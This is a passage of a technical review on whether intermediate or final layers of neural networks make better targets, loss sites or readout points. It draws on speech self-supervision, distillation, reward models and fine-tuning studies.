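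where $\hat h$ is the state rescaled to length 1. Hidden states are usually shorter in lower layers, which makes the gradient larger, and more similar states make it smaller. The same weight can therefore mean a much stronger or weaker push at another layer. The method is also very sensitive to the weight. At the last layer, halving it cut the average to 43.76%, and multiplying it by five cut it to 40.43%, below DAPO.

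Moving the loss to other tokens near the answer also removed most of the gain. A result that appears only at one exact combination of layer, token and weight may be partly luck, especially as the paper gives the best checkpoint of each run and reports no repeated runs for these settings. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because two other model sizes also improved.

The same loss scored only 42.6% when applied to the logits. The logits are a linear function of the normalised final state, so information can't explain the difference. The geometry changed, since two states can point in different directions while their logits are similar, or in similar directions while their logits differ. Explanations of why one layer is better than another also have to account for geometry.

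### Middle layers as sources of targets

All the methods so far change the intermediate layer during training. An intermediate layer can also supply the training target for another network. The model that provides the target stays fixed, so its upper layers don't have to adapt, and training doesn't use them.

Speech recognition has a successful example. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, wanted to train a masked-prediction model like BERT on audio, but recordings come with no vocabulary of sounds to predict. They made one in stages:

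1. Describe each short stretch of audio with 39 standard acoustic measurements, and sort these descriptions into 100 clusters.
2. Hide parts of the audio, and train a 12-layer transformer to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch.
3. Sort the trained model's layer-6 states into 500 clusters, and train a new model to predict those instead.
4. For larger models, repeat this with layer 9 of the second model.

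The loss acts on the top layer's output in every round. Only the source of the target changes. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the true speech sound each set of clusters removes, and the word error rate of a model trained on it, after fine-tuning for speech recognition:

| Source of the target | Uncertainty removed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurements, 100 clusters | 24% | 17.9% |
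| Acoustic measurements, 500 clusters | 28% | 18.4% |
| Layer 6 of the first model | 64% | 11.9% |
| Layer 9 of the second model | 70% | 10.8% |
| Labels from a supervised recogniser | 81% | 10.4% |

The last two sets of clusters come from different models, so the layer alone doesn't explain their difference. Comparing layers within each model is more informative. In the first model, clusters from layers 5 to 8 matched speech sounds much better than those from other layers. In the second, clusters from layer 5 through layer 12, the last layer, all matched them well.

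A plausible explanation is that the top layers specialise in whatever the model is trained to predict. The first model was trained to predict crude acoustic clusters, so its top layers became a worse source of information about speech sounds than its middle layers. The second was trained to predict clusters that already resembled speech sounds, so specialising did not have this effect. If this is right, premise 1 holds for speech models too, but whether premise 2 follows depends on how closely the training objective resembles what the supervisor wants.

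Two other methods take their training targets from upper layers, not only the last. In *data2vec*, Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on masked speech, images or text to predict the hidden states that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the unmasked input. The target averages several of the copy's top layers, which they found generally worked better than the top layer alone. In *MiniLMv2*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020) trained small models to reproduce the relations between a large model's attention vectors. For large teachers, they found that an upper-middle layer worked better than the last, and they chose layer 21 of 24 in BERT-large. This is one of the few results here that closely match premise 4, although it concerns attention vectors, not hidden states.

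### Why a good target can need a loss somewhere else

Suppose we train layer $l$ of a student model to match layer $m$ of a fixed teacher. The target layer $m$ determines what the student has to learn, so it should hold useful information in a form the student can predict. Which weights change depends on the loss layer $l$. This layer should lack some information that the target can supply, and the layers above it must be able to use the result. If that information is already easy to read from layer $l$, the loss will add little.

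Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision*, tested the second choice with the target held constant. They took HuBERT's clusters from layer 6 and trained a model to predict them from its last layer and from one intermediate layer as well. After fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech, the word error rates were:

| Layers with the loss | Word error rate |
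|---|---|
| 12 (original HuBERT) | 16.8% |
| 2 and 12 | 14.4% |
| 4 and 12 | 13.1% |
| 6 and 12 | 13.5% |
| 8 and 12 | 13.8% |
| 10 and 12 | 14.7% |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 13.4% |

The extra loss worked best at layer 4, although its target came from layer 6. Layer 4's lead over layer 6 is small and could be noise, but both did clearly better than layer 10, where information about speech sounds was already easy to read. In the original HuBERT, clusters from the first four layers matched speech sounds poorly, so those layers had the most room to improve. After training with the extra loss, clusters from every layer from 2 upwards matched speech sounds well.

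Part of the improvement over HuBERT comes from a change in how the new models encode position. Without that change, the error rate with the loss at layers 4 and 12 was 14.5%. The extra loss also lowered accuracy at identifying the speaker from 81.4% to 79.3%, presumably because the lower layers kept less information about the voice as they encoded more about speech sounds. Training an early layer to encode one kind of information may remove another kind that a later supervisor could use.

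The benefit also didn't carry over to supervised training. When Wang, Wu and colleagues added an intermediate loss during fine-tuning on transcripts, the error rate rose from 16.8% to 17.9% for the original HuBERT and from 13.1% to 16.7% for their own model. Reward-model training is also supervised fine-tuning, so extra reward losses at intermediate layers might hurt too, though transcribing speech is a very different task.

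### Matching layers in distillation

Distilling a language model through its intermediate layers requires choosing both where to place the losses in the student and which teacher layers to use as targets. *MTA* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate losses to existing methods that match the teacher's and student's output probabilities. When a 12-layer GPT-2 learns from the 48-layer version, *MTA* matches the student's layers 6, 9 and 12 to the teacher's layers at the same relative depths, 24, 36 and 48. The matched pairs therefore include the last layers of both models.

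One of their losses compares individual states after a learned projection into the teacher's space. The other compares distances:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}^{(l)} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big(d\big(u_i^{\text{student}},u_j^{\text{student}}\big)-d\big(u_i^{\text{teacher}},u_j^{\text{teacher}}\big)\Big)^2$$

Each $u_i$ is the average state for one word at the lowest matched layer, or for one noun or verb phrase at the higher matched layers. The function $d$ is the cosine distance, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for important pairs. This loss needs no projection because distances within the student can be compared with distances within the teacher even if the two models differ in width.

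Pham and colleagues measured how much the student's answers overlap with reference answers, on a 100-point scale. Adding the loss on states to a method called DistiLLM raised the average from 20.21 to 20.55. Adding the loss on distances instead raised it to 20.92, and adding both raised it to 21.45. Training DistiLLM for three times as long reached only 20.26, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Matching three layers worked best, and four or five did slightly worse.

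Pham and colleagues found that the choice of layers to match made less difference. With a 24-layer Qwen1.5 student, five schedules covering different parts of the upper half scored between 20.55 and 21.01, compared with 19.80 for DistiLLM. They didn't test a schedule that left out the last layer or used only lower layers, so their results don't show whether the upper-intermediate layers are especially good to match.

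Two other studies varied the layers more widely. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared ways of pairing teacher and student layers on six tasks and three architectures, and found that matching intermediate layers helps but the choice of pairs hardly matters. *DistillLens* (2026) matches the teacher's and student's logit-lens predictions at five intermediate layers. Using the first five layers, the last five below the top, or five spread through the network beat the same method without intermediate matching, and the spread-out layers did best. Much of the benefit may come from giving the student's lower layers a more direct training signal, as in deep supervision, rather than from better information at a particular depth of the teacher.

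## Whether fine-tuning makes the last layer sufficient

Most of the evidence for intermediate layers comes from frozen backbones, including the 2- to 16-point gains that Skean and colleagues found on text embeddings. But people who build reward models usually train the backbone along with the head. The main objection to premise 4 is that this training removes the problem, because it can adapt the last layer to the new objective after pretraining adapted it to next-word prediction.

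### How training can repair the last layer

In the earlier two-bit example, the last layer stored $s = a + 0.01b$, and a linear head could not read $b$, the bit the supervisor needed. Now let training change how the last layer writes its state, so that $s = ca + \varepsilon b$, starting from $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Use $s$ itself as the reward. Suppose the chosen answer always has $b=+1$ and the rejected one $b=-1$, while $a$ is random in both. The reward difference and the gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss are

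$$\Delta = c\,(a_c-a_r)+2\varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\varepsilon} = -2\,\mathbb E\big[1-\sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial c} = -\mathbb E\big[(1-\sigma(\Delta))(a_c-a_r)\big]$$

At the start, the gradient is −0.99 for $\varepsilon$ and +0.38 for $c$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.11 and lowers $c$ to 0.96. After ten steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.73 and $c$ is 0.69, so the sign of $s$ always matches $b$ and a linear head can recover $b$ perfectly from $s$. Training only the head cannot do this, because a linear head can only rescale and shift $s$.

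Another, more general argument for the last layer is that training could make every block above layer $l$ output zero, so that $h^{(L)} = h^{(l)}$. A network with its head on the last layer can therefore represent anything it could with its head on layer $l$. If layer $l$ still does better after full training, either training failed to find equally good weights or the extra layers overfitted.

Fine-tuning seems to change the last layers of the network most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 if a layer's representation stays the same. The largest changes came between about 90% of the depth and the last layer, where similarity was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot model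 with a 32-layer language backbone, one trained to output actions as tokens and the other as continuous numbers. The two versions' hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, but only 0.92 to 0.94 at the last layer.

Even if fine-tuning changes the top layers a lot, the last layer may not be the best one to read. In the version with continuous actions, probes for episode length explained 94.1% of the variance at layer 24 and 91.5% at the last layer.

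### Where trained reward models form a preference

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two finished reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The method adapts the logit lens by applying the reward head's direction $w$ to the state at every layer. For a preferred and a rejected answer, it computes

$$\Delta^{(l)} = w^\top h_T^{(l)}(\text{preferred}) - w^\top h_T^{(l)}(\text{rejected})$$

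and records the first depth at which this difference reaches half its final value. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 200 pairs of answers for each quality, or 95 for verbosity:

| Quality | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90% ± 13 | 73% ± 26 |
| Safety | 90% ± 11 | 78% ± 22 |
| Correctness | 91% ± 11 | 64% ± 34 |
| Verbosity | 93% ± 6 | 68% ± 24 |

Skywork-Reward's preference forms around layer 29, which fits the objection. ArmoRM's preference forms earlier and much less consistently. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which has 19 separate scores and weights them differently for each prompt. The measurement may also contribute, because it replaces the 19 directions with their average.

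Neither result shows which layer would make the best reward signal. In Skywork-Reward, the final difference for helpfulness averages 6.4, so a difference of 1 at layer 16 would not count as a formed preference, even though a head there would already rank the pair correctly. The lens also reads every layer along a direction learned for the last one, so it can miss a preference that an earlier layer stores in another form. A better test would train a new head on each layer of the finished model.

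Nadaf also swapped the outputs of individual blocks between the two answers. In one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed most to the difference in reward, yet swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward block's output had the largest effect. This is hard to explain because no layer comes after the last feed-forward block, so apart from the final normalisation, swapping its output should change the reward by about as much as it contributes. The swapping results may therefore be unreliable.

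In Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on ordinary reward models, a middle layer did better than the models' own heads, which suggests that fine-tuning does not make the last layer sufficient. However, picking the best layer may have inflated the middle layer's advantage.

### Reading several layers of a trained backbone

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, trained readers on RoBERTa under several conditions. A small network at each selected layer compresses the state into a short list of "concept" values, and layer attention combines the lists separately for each label. The task was to assign up to 28 emotion labels to a text. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the labels, so rare emotions count as much as common ones:

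| Backbone | Layers read | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then frozen | Several | 0.380 |
| Trained together with the reader | Several | 0.459 |
| Trained together with the reader | Last | 0.459 |
| Fine-tuned for the task, then frozen | Several | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuned with an ordinary head | Last | 0.523 |

The reader put most of its weight on late layers when the backbone was fine-tuned first, but its weights stayed spread over the network when the two trained together. A plausible reason is that an ordinary head reads only the last layer, so training has to move useful information there, which isn't necessary when the reader has access to every layer.

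The equal scores in the second and third rows are better evidence than attention weights, which are a poor guide to where information lies. Once the backbone could adapt, reading several layers gained nothing over reading the last one. A simpler version without the extra concept losses gave a similar result, with 0.451 for several layers and 0.463 for the last. Reading several layers led by 0.02 on one of the other measures, however. The study didn't test reading only the last layer of a frozen backbone, so it can't show how large the gap was before fine-tuning.

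*ReverseEOL* (2026) takes text embeddings from three language models without first training the models to produce them. The last layer was consistently worse than the best one, and the second-to-last was usually the best or close to it.

After training for retrieval, the last layer can hold more useful detail than the usual single vector captures. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) includes a deliberately hard test where two documents contain the same codes and symbols but pair them differently. Using its single vector, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a trained retrieval model, picked the right document only 31.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Comparing the last layer's states token by token raised this to 56.8%. For another model, jina-embeddings-v4, adding this comparison to the single vector raised the score on 24 document-search tasks from 76.3 to 81.4. Some of the last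 layer's apparent weakness can therefore come from reading only one of its tokens.

### Pretraining on related data

A backbone can also adapt to a new kind of task before the final head is attached. *ABot-M0* (2026) describes a robot model whose vision-language backbone was first trained on about 6 million robot trajectories. When the action head took the last layer as input, the model succeeded in 71.0% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies seven conditions such as lighting and camera position. It succeeded in 69.0% with a layer at about 70% of the depth and in 67.4% with the last 16 layers together.

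Differences of 2 to 4 points from single training runs are weak evidence. Most of the last layer's lead also came from one of the seven conditions, changes to the robot itself, where it scored 63.7% against the intermediate layer's 49.9%. The intermediate layer did better on three of the other six. When Liu and colleagues froze this pretrained backbone and tested every layer, the last one was close to the best on LIBERO but far behind on CALVIN. Training on robot data evidently doesn't make the last layer a good choice for every robot task.

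### Moving useful features to the output

*Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a 50-layer image model from Meta that learns by matching images and videos with captions. Its best layers for other tasks were intermediate ones, such as layer 32 for tracking objects and layer 39 for estimating depth. The researchers then used a shorter stage of training called alignment tuning to bring these features to the output.

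For language tasks, they discarded the three layers above layer 47, attached layer 47 to a small Llama model and trained on text about images and videos. Afterwards, layer 47, now the last layer, was the best one for every category of language task they tested. These categories included locating objects from a description. The training data for this stage did not include that task, so the improvement on it must have come largely from features the model already had.

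For spatial tasks, one loss trained the last layer to match layer 41 of a frozen copy of the same model. A second loss trained it to make similarities between image patches match those from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The first loss is much like HuBERT's, with an intermediate layer supplying the target for the last layer.

| Frozen features | Best layer before | Last layer before | Best layer after | Last layer after |
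|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking score | 56.8 | 42.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Segmentation score | 41.5 | 38.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.262 | 0.275 |

Alignment tuning removed the gap in tracking and most of it in the other two tasks. But in depth estimation, the new last layer was still worse than the original model's best layer. Some of the improvement in tracking comes from SAM, because matching layer 41 alone worked less well.

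Fine-tuning the whole model for the final task makes alignment tuning less important. On COCO, an object-detection benchmark, the original model scored 57.0 and the aligned model 57.8 after full fine-tuning. On LVIS, which has more object categories, they scored 51.9 and 54.2.

### Gaps that remain after fine-tuning

The same project also provides evidence against the objection. While choosing a method for language alignment, the researchers trained the encoder with its output taken from three layers. Layer 41 averaged 76.9, layer 47 averaged 78.1 and layer 50, the last, averaged 75.9. Almost all of layer 47's lead over layer 50 came from questions about documents and charts, where layer 47 scored 65.9 and layer 50 scored 56.6. In principle, the top three layers could have learned to pass layer 47's state through, but they did not do so with this amount of training. Layer 47 is at 94% of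 the depth, slightly above the range recommended in premise 4.

Pinto (2025), in *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, reports a larger advantage for intermediate layers. The study used five models that encode molecules, two of them transformers, to predict 22 properties relevant to drug design. With frozen models, the best intermediate layer outperformed the last in 81% of cases, with an average improvement of 5.4%. Pinto then fine-tuned each model up to the chosen layer and discarded the layers above. An intermediate layer outperformed the last in 71% of these cases, and the average improvement was 8.5%.

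Those win rates are weaker evidence for intermediate layers than they seem, because each model has several intermediate layers and only one last layer. The models have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so if all layers were equally good and chance decided which scored highest, an intermediate layer would win in about 84% of cases. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results also inflates the average gains, and Pinto trained each configuration only once. Still, layers that did well when frozen tended to do well after fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the differences are real. With limited data, removing the upper layers may also reduce overfitting.

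Fine-tuning can also make the last layer worse on unfamiliar data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reviews two possible reasons. In neural collapse, the last layer's states for each class gather around a single point. In the tunnel effect, the later layers compress representations that a linear classifier could already separate, which harms performance on new kinds of data. Chang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment fits this pattern, since the fine-tuned GPT-2's last layer did worse than layer 10 only on unfamiliar sequences.

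### Choosing a layer for each kind of training

With a frozen backbone, the evidence for intermediate layers applies directly. A linear head has few weights to learn, so it needs relatively few labels, and comparing layers takes little compute.

A frozen backbone may lack what the task needs, however. *Now We Know?* (2026) tests models for satellite images, including TerraMind. On a flood-mapping dataset, TerraMind scored 0.894 frozen and 0.889 fine-tuned. On sea-ice mapping, the frozen version with a linear reader scored only 0.092, compared with 0.627 after fine-tuning. With a larger reader, the scores were closer, at 0.423 frozen and 0.558 fine-tuned.

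Light adaptation trains a small number of added weights, either in a reader on top of a frozen model or throughout the network, as in LoRA. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, a linear adapter on a frozen model's last layer took under two hours to train on eight GPUs and raised the average retrieval score from 80.1 to 81.3. Training a similarly sized model for retrieval with LoRA took 6.5 to 12 hours on eight larger GPUs.

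*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that hidden states change much less when most weights stay frozen, and that full fine-tuning changes the deepest layer most clearly. After light adaptation, the last layer may therefore keep more of the form it had for next-word prediction. AdaJudge's results are consistent with this, since adding new blocks above the last layer still helped a reward model trained with LoRA. Comparing frozen layers is probably a reasonable guide for lightly adapted models, but a developer should still include the last layer in the final test.

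Full training needs the most computation and usually the most labelled data. The last layer is a sensible default, and Hidden-Align, which trained the whole network, found it the best place to apply its loss. Each extra layer tested needs another training run, so Pinto suggests comparing frozen layers first and fine-tuning only the most promising. If a lower layer does equally well, it saves computation in training and in use. The comparison should include answers unlike the training data, because the last layer's advantage is least certain there.
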